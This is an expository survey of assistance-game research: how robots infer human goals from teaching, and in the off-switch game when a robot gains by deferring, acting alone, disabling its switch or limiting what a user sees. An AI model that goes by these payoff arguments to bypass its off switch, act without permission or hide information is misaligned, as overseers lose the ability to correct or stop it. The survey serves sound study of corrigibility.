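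The navigation experiment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests the same idea on a larger problem. A simulated human steered around a grid for the first half of the time. Then the robot started from a random square and acted on the reward function it had inferred. An "expert" human went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. An "instructive" human gave up some reward to follow a path that resembled what the robot would expect on average from someone with her preferences. In the paper's example, she visited both of the rewarding areas. Across 500 random reward functions, built from either 3 or 10 features of the map, the robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations, and made significantly smaller errors in the reward function it inferred and the behaviour it predicted.

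The instructive human did best when the robot assumed her behaviour was moderately noisy. A robot learns nothing from any path if it assumes she acts at random. If it assumes she acts perfectly, many reward functions predict exactly the same path, so she cannot show it which one is hers.

### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that this last problem can leave a person unable to correct a robot at all. A robot is "literal" if it assumes that the human acts as if she were alone.

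A human and a literal robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two are already in place, one on top of the other. The human adds the third block and the robot adds the fourth. The human wants either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1.

If she wants the low shape, she must put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is equally good, so someone who isn't thinking about the robot chooses each half the time. A block at the side is therefore only twice as likely under the low shape as under the tall one. If the robot's belief in the low shape was b, it becomes

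2b / (1 + b)

This is always below 1 unless the robot was already certain. It is also a maximum, because the formula already assumes that she never errs. In general, if her action is one of k equally good actions under her true goal and one of m under the other goal, the likelihood ratio can't exceed m/k. When k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from her action.

Now suppose the robot is 70% sure she wants the tall shape, but she wants the low one. She puts her block at the side. The robot's belief in the low shape rises from 0.30 to 0.46, which is still less than half, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side and again completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below one third, meaning the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it will build that shape whatever she does.

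A teaching human thinks about how the robot will react. Suppose she imagines a literal robot that makes random errors, with a noise level of 1. After a side block, this robot is nearly undecided about her goal and adds another side block with probability 0.46. After a top block, it is certain that she wants the tall shape, and it wrongly adds another block on top with a probability of only 0.12. If she wants the tall shape, she now expects 1.76 from a top block and 1.08 from a side block. If she wants the low shape, she expects 0.92 from a side block and −0.24 from a top block. This breaks the tie, making a top block the best action for the tall shape and a side block the best action for the low one.

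A robot that expects her to reason this way interprets a side block as "low" and a top block as "tall". If she makes no errors, one block makes the robot certain of the shape, whatever it believed before. Even if her noise level is 0.5, a side block raises its belief in the low shape from 0.30 to 0.66, enough for it to build that shape. She gives up nothing by signalling, because a top block was always as good as a side block for the tall shape.

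This works only because she imagines a robot that makes mistakes. If the imagined robot never made any, it would complete the tall shape after either move, so both moves would be worth the same to her and neither could serve as a signal. The rarer she imagines its mistakes to be, the less the moves differ in value, and the more reliably she has to pick the better one for the code to work.

The experiments are curves calculated for this two-shape game, with no human subjects. As the human's noise falls, the literal robot's belief levels off at 2b/(1 + b), while the belief of the robot that expects teaching passes one half and approaches 1. This can happen even from a starting belief of 1%, if the human is precise enough.

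Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies in any game they call action-separable. In such a game, every goal has a teaching action that is not also a best teaching action for another goal, and using it loses no reward compared with a game in which the robot knew the goal from the start. Checking a game for this takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of human and robot actions, far less than solving an assistance game usually requires. The office-supplies game does not qualify, because the human has three actions to signal infinitely many values of θ and sometimes gives up reward to do so. The proof also assumes perfectly rational players. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the games in which one action still fits several goals after teaching, where the robot would need more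 than one step.

### When people do not teach

A robot that expects teaching can misread someone who isn't teaching. If she wants the tall shape and casually puts her block at the side, it builds the low one. The block game's payoffs give the average reward for each pairing, out of a possible 2, when the tall shape has a probability of 70%:

| | Literal robot | Robot that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
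| Human acts as if alone | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Human teaches | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this order holds in every game where human and robot share a reward. A literal robot paired with a teaching human never does worse than a robot that expects teaching paired with a human who acts as if alone. The proof has three steps, each true by definition. The robot that expects teaching is the best partner for a teacher, so 2.0 is at least 1.4. With a literal robot, teaching is no worse for the human than acting as if alone, so the lower 1.4 is at least the upper 1.4. The literal robot is the best partner for someone who acts as if alone, so 1.4 is at least 1.3.

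The theorem ranks the pairings but doesn't settle which robot to build, because that depends on how people behave. In the block game, a robot that expects teaching does better than one that doesn't if more than one person in seven teaches.

Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. Some participants earned only their own points. Others believed that another person would learn from their route, and also earned that learner's points. The researchers tested how often a literal robot and a robot designed to expect teaching could work out which colours were dangerous. The robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were, as the theorem predicts. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference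 was not statistically significant. It did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the would-be teachers. In a simulation of that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the robot that expected teaching would still have been more accurate than the literal robot. People must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

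A better model of the teachers did not help either. A mixture of the two models predicted their routes far more accurately, but a robot using it inferred the dangerous colours no better. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts behaviour better can even lead to worse inferences, because its predictions may be better overall while its likelihood ratios are wrong.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot expecting teaching responds more strongly to what people do, and so gives them more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block game, someone who knows the code can get either shape from this robot, but only one from the literal robot. If she doesn't know the code, the more responsive robot treats her casual choice as an instruction. Their argument is therefore strongest when the user has had time to learn how the robot interprets her choices.

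### Working out a code together

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a human and a robot could do if they had to develop such a code through use. Their game repeats for T rounds. In each round the human has a preference, which may differ from the previous round's, and takes an action. The robot sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward they both receive, which the robots above could not see.

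They measure success by assistance regret, which is how much less total reward the two players earned than the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have. Finding that pair can be hard even for a single planner who controls both players. If she has two signals for ten drinks, the planner has to decide which drinks the signals stand for, and the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the size of the game. So they compare the players' reward with 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's reward. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts think are different turn out to be the same.

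Their algorithms fall short of this target by a total that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on how a string of the human's actions can announce a new code, the total shortfall grows only as about T^(1/2), which is the best possible rate. In this method, the human changes her strategy rarely and the robot adapts quickly to each change.

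The guarantee fails if her preferences can shift in response to how the two have played. With three drinks, two signals and a reward of 1 for the right drink, some fixed code would, in hindsight, have been right at least two-thirds of the time. An opponent who picks each preference after studying the players' past behaviour can keep their average reward to one half at most, so they lose at least one-sixth per round on average, however long they play. The method also requires the human to follow an optimisation algorithm, which few people would do of their own accord. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction with one fixed preference, which is closer to that of a robot with a regular user.

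### What teachers leave out

Even a willing teacher can't pay attention to everything. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may steer it carefully around her laptop and pay little attention to how close the mug comes to people. A robot that applies one noise level to the whole demonstration may conclude that she doesn't mind hot coffee near people. In effect, she has a separate noise level for each feature of the task, and hers is very high for distance from people.

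*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on an earlier method that sorts features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements, which it picks for the highest expected information gain. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so most of its questions are too.

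In simulations with a robot arm, this approach produced 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the person had neglected two features. In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues also tested telling the person which feature the robot was unsure about. Both the revised belief and the explanation improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether a robot can identify them itself.

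Directing her attention also has a drawback. If she judges two movements only by their distance from the person, her answer doesn't show how to weigh that distance against the laptop's safety. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations improved performance at first, but it declined as the questions continued. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

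## When is it worth letting the human decide before acting?

So far the robot has gathered evidence about the human and then made its own choice. It can also leave the choice to her by proposing an action and waiting for her to allow it or stop it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how unsure the robot is and how well she would judge the action.

Interest in this question grew out of a worry about off switches. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine usually can't achieve its goal once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to find out when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off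 switch.

### The game and its payoffs

The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. U may be negative, and switching the robot off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her (disabling the switch is one way to do this). It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means telling her what it would like to do and waiting while she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff:

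| Robot's move | Payoff if she would switch it off | Payoff if she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Defers | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. Deferring then has an expected reward of E[π(U)U], averaged over the robot's belief about U. Without her, the robot would act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off otherwise, for an expected reward of max(E[U], 0). The robot's incentive to defer is the difference:

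Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.75 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once yields 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on average. If the human is a perfect judge, she lets the good action through and stops the bad one, so deferring yields 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 on average. Δ, the gain from deferring, is therefore 0.5.

### Why deferring to a perfect judge never loses

A perfect judge lets the action go ahead when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so deferring to her yields max(U, 0). This is always at least as large as both U and 0. The same holds on average, so deferring does at least as well as either acting at once or switching off, and Δ is never negative.

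We can also work out its size. Compared with acting at once, deferring gains the harm that she prevents. Compared with switching off, it gains the benefit that she allows. Δ is the smaller of the two:

Δ = min{ E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0) }

Δ is positive only if the robot thinks the action could be harmful and could also be beneficial. Being unsure what she wants is not enough. In the drinks example, the robot is only 70% sure she wants coffee, but the wrong drink is worth 0, the same as no drink. Pouring coffee can't be worse than switching off, so Δ is zero. If the wrong drink were worth −1, because she would have to get up and pour it away, then pouring at once would yield 0.4, deferring would yield 0.7, and Δ would be 0.3.

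If the human is a perfect judge, Δ is the expected value of perfect information about U, because she makes the choice the robot would make if it knew U.

The result holds however confident the robot is. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +2 and sees a 1% chance that it is worth −2, it still gains 0.02 by deferring. But the result requires the human to know U, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information should sometimes avoid being shut down, even when the human is perfectly rational.

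A switch that goes off at random gives the robot no such incentive. Suppose a loose wire lets the robot continue with a fixed probability p, whatever it is doing. Waiting then yields pE[U], which can't exceed max(E[U], 0). In the +2 or −2 example, a wire that cuts the power half the time reduces the robot's expected reward from 1 to 0.5, so the robot has a reason to bypass it. The robot has a reason to preserve a real off switch because the human is more likely to press it when the action is bad. If the robot modelled her as part of the environment, like lightning, it would lose that reason.

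### What happens when the judge makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring yields

0.75 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.25 × e × 2 = 1.5 − 2e

so its gain over acting at once is 0.5 − 2e. At an error rate of 20% the gain is 0.1, and at 25% it is zero. Every mistake here costs the same, so, as with the words heard through the door, deferring pays only if she is right more often than the robot's own best guess. A robot that was 99% sure would lose 0.02 by deferring to someone who errs 2% of the time.

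Good's theorem doesn't rule out these losses, because a robot that defers can't ignore the human's decision. The table compares deferring with hearing the same decision as advice and then choosing freely.

| Her error rate | Expected reward from deferring | Gain from deferring | Gain from hearing her verdict as advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
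| 30% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0.3 |

At an error rate of 30%, the robot would still think the action has a 0.56 probability of being good after she says "stop". If it treats her verdict as advice, it goes ahead and loses nothing by having listened, but if it has deferred to her, it must stop. At an error rate of 90%, her advice is useful again because the robot can do the opposite of what she says, but deferring to her is worse than switching off.

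Advice is worth as much as deferring whenever the gain from deferring isn't negative, not just in these rows. Deferring beats acting at once if the actions she would stop are harmful on average, and it beats switching off if the actions she would allow are beneficial on average. Under the same two conditions, a robot free to ignore her would follow her verdict either way. So in the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to submit to her decision only when it expects that it would agree with her after hearing it.

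For the same reason, the robot in this game gains nothing more from being bound by her decision than from hearing it. It defers because it has no other way to find out what she thinks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

### Uncertainty against unreliability

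Most actions have more than two possible values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also calculate Δ for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For such a belief, integration by parts gives

E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]

where π′(U) is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value. To get Δ, we subtract what the robot could achieve without her.

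If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so we subtract μ. That leaves σ²E[π′] minus μ times the probability that she switches the robot off. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so we subtract 0. That leaves σ²E[π′] minus |μ| times the probability that she lets it go ahead. In both cases, the probability is that of a correction, meaning that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. So

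Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction)

The term |μ| Pr(correction) is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections came at random. The term σ²E[π′] is what it gains because her corrections depend on the action's value. This gain is large when the robot is very uncertain about that value and her decisions respond strongly to it. If E[π′] is negative, she tends to stop the better actions, and deferring can never leave the robot better off.

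For a noisily rational human, π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), and the condition for deferring becomes simple. Δ is positive exactly when

σ² > 2β|μ|

To see why, suppose an action is worth either u or −u, and μ is positive. The robot's odds that the action is good are e^(2μu/σ²) to 1, and the human's odds of judging it correctly are e^(u/β) to 1. Her odds are better than the robot's when σ² > 2βμ. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, because both exponents are proportional to u. So the rule from the two-outcome example still applies, and the robot should defer if she can judge whether the action is good better than it can.

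Here is Δ for an action with an expected value of 1 and three different humans:

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Perfect judge (β = 0) | Slightly noisy (β = 0.5) | Very noisy (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.10 | −0.44 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.45 |

The very noisy column resembles an example in *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt that the car should drive there safely, and the toddler would be unlikely to understand a problem with its driving or respond sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They add that the argument concerns limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But the calculation uses the car's own estimates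 of σ and β, so a car that overestimated both its knowledge and its passenger's unreliability would withhold the switch from a competent adult too.

As σ approaches zero, the incentive to defer disappears even with a perfect judge. The robot already knows what she would decide, so deferring and choosing for itself come to the same thing. With a judge who makes any mistakes at all, Δ becomes negative. For example, if the robot is certain that an action is worth 2 and she wrongly stops one good action in a hundred, deferring yields 1.98 and acting yields 2, so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot is certain of U, deferring is among its best options only if she is perfectly rational. (A designer could keep σ artificially high, but at the cost of making the robot less useful.)

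A robot that doesn't defer may switch itself off instead of acting, as it does when μ is negative and the human is unreliable. If μ is exactly zero, the robot has no preference between acting and switching off for her mistakes to override, so deferring to a noisily rational human is worthwhile at any noise level.

### Mistakes of other kinds

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions that people's errors follow the softmax formula and that a robot's belief is a bell curve. They reason that a human with two options can err only by picking the worse one, so any kind of irrationality amounts to some probability of doing so. This probability may differ between good and bad actions.

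Their result reduces the robot's decision to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. Deferring beats acting at once when

P(bad) × P(she stops it, if bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(she stops it, if good) × average benefit

The kind of mistake the user makes can therefore matter more than how often she makes one. Suppose the action is still worth +2 with probability 0.75, but is now worth −5 otherwise, so acting at once yields 0.25 on average. Suppose also that two users are each wrong a quarter of the time. The cautious one stops every bad action and a third of the good ones, so deferring to her yields 1, a gain of 0.75. The careless one approves everything, so deferring to her yields 0.25, the same as acting at once.

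This account doesn't hold for every belief and every form of irrationality, although Wängberg and colleagues present it as if it did. Multiplying an average benefit by an average probability of deciding correctly gives the right answer only if the human's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so the five numbers undervalue her judgment. In the table's case with σ = 1 and β = 0.5, using them gives a gain from deferring of −0.09, but the actual gain is zero.

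In the one-robot game, a less reliable human is always less worth deferring to, but this doesn't always hold with two robots. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two robots that can each choose between two actions or ask the human to choose. When the robots are unsure whether the best action for one depends on what the other does, a robot can, under some conditions, become more inclined to ask as the human becomes less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to the interaction between the robots.

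### Learning first, then deciding whether to defer

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U, and the game doesn't model how it formed that belief. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this stage. In a signalling game, a player with private knowledge sends a message to a player without it. Here the message is a list of the human's preferences. In the paper's example, she wants to make a good risotto and tells the robot which of various amounts of butter she prefers. The robot estimates her tastes from this list and comes up with a new recipe. It can then use the new recipe, keep her usual one, or let her choose between them.

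They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own reward. This doesn't change the robot's calculation, because with two options, aiming for the worse one and picking it by mistake have the same result. Their stronger criticism is that the robot in the 2017 version never learns anything about the human's preferences.

With learning included, the original conclusions survive:

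| | Robot certain of her preferences | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human perfectly rational | Deferring ties with the robot's best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human makes random errors | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the size of the uncertainty and the errors |

When the human makes random errors, a robot defers only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty isn't always enough. Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated set of tastes and 30 noisy preferences. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. Robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes did, and how accurately they calculated it made little difference. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, because robots built on them risk disabling their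 own off switches. This conclusion goes further than the result, because a robot can act without asking and still leave its off switch connected.

The paper also considers a human who must make some effort to answer. A robot that is certain of her preferences then never defers, even to a perfect judge, because her answer can't improve on its choice and the effort makes deferring worse. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain outweighs the effort. In the +2 or −2 example, an effort penalty of 0.1 would cancel the benefit of deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time.

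In another version, she makes no random errors but can't tell which of two nearly equal recipes is better, and she may say so. Benavoli and colleagues subtract a small penalty when she can't decide. A robot that is certain of her tastes then has a reason not to defer only when the recipes are too close for her to decide. When the difference is larger, she always picks the better recipe, so the robot loses nothing by letting her choose.

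### Options she cannot rank

A person may also hesitate because an option is better in one way and worse in another. Suppose coffee beats tea by 1 on taste but loses by 1 on sleep quality. If she has to choose, she may weigh taste against sleep differently from day to day. If taste gets an average weight of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will choose coffee on about 84% of days. If coffee were slightly better on both counts, she would choose it every time, however the weights varied.

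Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that this kind of forced choice makes a perfectly rational person look error-prone. A robot that is certain of her average weights will count the tea days as mistakes. It calculates that coffee is worth 0.2 more than tea, so deferring would lose 0.2 on the 16% of days when she chooses tea, and it pours the coffee without asking. The problem could be common, because developers who train language models on human preferences usually ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them say that neither is better.

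Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let the human say that she can't rank the options, and to have the robot learn several separate measures of value instead of a single average. The robot then treats one option as better only if it wins without trading one measure off against another. The researchers prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is clearly better, and they say that this recovers the original result. But the guarantee is weaker than the original, which was that deferring to a rational human is the best option for an uncertain robot with a single measure of value. With several measures, acting at once may also be undominated, and the theorem gives the robot no reason to prefer either.

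## What if the machine knows things the human does not?

In the off-switch game, a robot can't lose by deferring to a perfectly rational human, because she knows exactly what the proposed action is worth. People often don't know this. Suppose a person wants coffee with milk, and only the robot has detected that the milk is sour. If it only asks whether to go ahead, she will say yes. She knows her own tastes and reasons correctly, but the value of the drink also depends on a fact she doesn't know.

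Write o_H for what she observes. If the robot always asks, a rational human allows the action when its average value, given o_H, is positive. Always deferring therefore yields

E[ max( E[U | o_H], 0 ) ]

If she knows U, this is the average of max(U, 0), as in the original game. The less she observes, the smaller it gets. For a robot that decides alone, the expression is the same but with its own observation, o_R, in place of o_H, and the result can be larger or smaller than hers. The two often do best by dividing the decisions between them.

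### Deleting files

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, analyses this case. The robot's options and the shared payoff are the same as before, but the action's value now depends on a hidden state of the world, and each player may see only part of it. The human is perfectly rational, and asking her does not reduce the payoff. The aim is to find the pair of strategies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected payoff.

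In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The robot has some code for the job, which works either on 1.0 only (legacy) or on 2.0 only (modern), and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
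| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The two errors differ in cost because modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly.

Suppose the robot always asks. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

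Now suppose the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. Modern code yields 2.5 on average, because the human refuses it on version 1.0 and agrees to it on version 2.0. The overall expected payoff is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of strategies. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused for fear of a crash. On version 2.0, acting alone makes nothing worse, because she would have let the legacy code run and fail anyway.

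So if only the payoff matters, a robot serving a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without her permission. Garber and colleagues don't conclude that this is always desirable, since the payoff may leave out some of what she cares about.

### When one player has nothing to add

The answer is simple when one player's observations are redundant, meaning that they add no information about the state to what the other player has observed. If the robot's observations are redundant, some best pair of strategies has the robot always defer, and if the human's are redundant, some best pair has the robot never defer. In both cases, the better-informed player can make every decision without missing any information about the state.

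In the original off-switch game, the robot's observations are redundant. They can be redundant even when the human is unsure what the action will do, as long as the robot has no further evidence about it. The human's observations include her knowledge of her own preferences, so they are redundant only if the robot already knows whatever matters about those preferences too.

Unlimited communication has a similar effect. If the robot can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer. In the file example, it would only have to tell her which code it has. She would then make every decision correctly, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. If instead she can tell the robot everything, it never needs to defer.

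### Better information, less deference

These results might suggest that a robot will defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that this can be wrong, using a variant of the file example with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

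At first, the user can see only the first digit of her version number. If it is 1, running code A is worth −0.5 on average and running code B is worth −1, so she refuses whichever code she thinks the robot has. If it is 2, she agrees. The robot does best by asking every time, for an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Suppose she can now see the whole version number. In the best pair of strategies, the robot runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which she refuses on version 1.0 and allows on the other two. The robot asks half as often as it did when she knew less, and the expected payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

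Her new knowledge lets her approve code B on version 1.1, where it is worth 3. But the same answers are wrong for code A on both older versions, because she would block it where it is worth 1 and allow it where it is worth −2. The robot avoids one of these mistakes by not asking about code A. If it still asked every time, the better-informed user would get 7/6, more than before but less than 4/3.

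Keeping the robot ignorant can also backfire. In another of their examples, a robot fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert, and it asks her first unless there are many bugs. If it can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many", it asks only when there are few.

Limited communication can also reduce deference. Suppose the robot may find itself in any of three situations, two of them rare. In Garber and colleagues' example, a robot that can send no messages always defers. With a choice of two messages, it can tell her which of the rare situations it is in and act alone in the common one, so it hardly ever defers. With three messages it can tell her everything and always defer again. (With the payoffs they give, a robot with two messages does equally well by always deferring, but raising one payoff slightly makes acting alone strictly better.)

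A designer might prefer to stop the robot from ever acting alone, however much acting alone would gain. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single shared reward with five separate goals. Deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness and low impact all take priority over doing the task. Nayebi proves that this guarantees deference in a single round of the partially observable game. In the file example, a robot that always asked and couldn't describe its code would give up 3/4 of a unit of payoff.

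### Why partners can't lose by learning more

In all these examples, better information changed how often the robot deferred but never lowered the best payoff the pair could achieve. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) compares what different sets of observations are worth to players who share a payoff, and Garber and colleagues apply its result to the off-switch game.

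The argument extends Good's theorem to two players. When the human's observations improve, she can still ignore the extra detail, or blur it with random noise, so that she effectively sees what she saw before. She and the robot can then get their old payoff by following their old strategies. Their best pair of strategies must therefore be at least as good as before.

It matters who holds the information. Suppose there are two digits, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and acting is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If the human sees one digit and the robot sees the other, they can get at most 3/4. If the human learns only whether the digits differ and the robot learns nothing, they get 1. Together they know less than before, but the human has the one fact they need. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither player could have obtained that fact by blurring their own digit.

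When players' interests conflict, information can hurt the person who has it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, discusses a game devised by Martin Osborne. Ann chooses a row and Ben a column at the same time, and each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Ben's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2/3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

This is one of two equally likely states. In the other, the Middle and Right columns swap places. If neither player knows the state, Middle and Right are gambles for Ben, and Left is better on average whatever Ann does. Ben therefore picks Left, so Ann picks Bottom, and both get 2.

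Now suppose Ben learns the state and Ann knows that he has. He will pick whichever of Middle and Right is better for him in that state, since it gives him more than Left whether Ann plays Top or Bottom. Ann would get 0 from Bottom, so she switches to Top and Ben gets 1. He can't protect himself by promising to ignore what he knows, because Ann can see that he would gain by breaking the promise. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, points out that if Ann didn't know Ben was informed, she would stay with Bottom and he would get 3. Ben is therefore worse off because Ann reacts to his knowledge. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example, games with a first-mover advantage, in which the second mover is worse off for seeing the first move.

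When a human and a robot have the same payoff, better information can't lower the payoff from their best pair of strategies, because neither gains from a change of strategy that makes the other worse off. With other strategies, it can. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human better information can lower the payoff if she ignores what the robot's decision to ask reveals.

### What a request tells her

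In the first file example, the robot asks only about modern code, so a user who knows its strategy can infer from the question that the code is modern. This inference doesn't change her answer, but *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which such an inference could prevent an accident.

A warehouse robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she treats a request for permission as routine, she will say yes. Asking would also lose time worth 100, so the robot pulls the item without asking, and the shelf collapses.

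If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer from the request that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the grasp. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she is an operator who would rather go ahead despite the hazard. Even so, this convention gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking. It works only if the robot doesn't also ask about safe shelves.

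Tong's robot can only proceed or ask. If it could cancel the grasp, as in the off-switch game, it might avoid the accident without the operator's help. Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn that the shelf is unsafe. She needs to see only one accident, because nine in ten grasps from a damaged shelf end in a spill or a collapse and none from a sound shelf do. By asking, the robot can spare her from having to learn this through an accident, even though she will ignore the first request, provided that she takes it into account the next time.

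### Hiding things for the user's benefit

So far, what the human could observe was fixed, but a robot may also be able to change it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether a robot that fully shares a person's goals would ever choose to show her less. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given her strictly more information.

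A robot with no private information never needs to do this. In one of their examples, a robot installs some software on a machine where error logging is off. The installation works half the time. If the user then runs an experiment, she gains 1 if it worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run the experiment, for a payoff of 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. The best robot therefore turns logging on and lets her see its failures. (Robots trained on people's ratings can have the opposite incentive. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis that also covers observation interference and the off switch, describes how such training can lead to deception when people see only part of what happened.)

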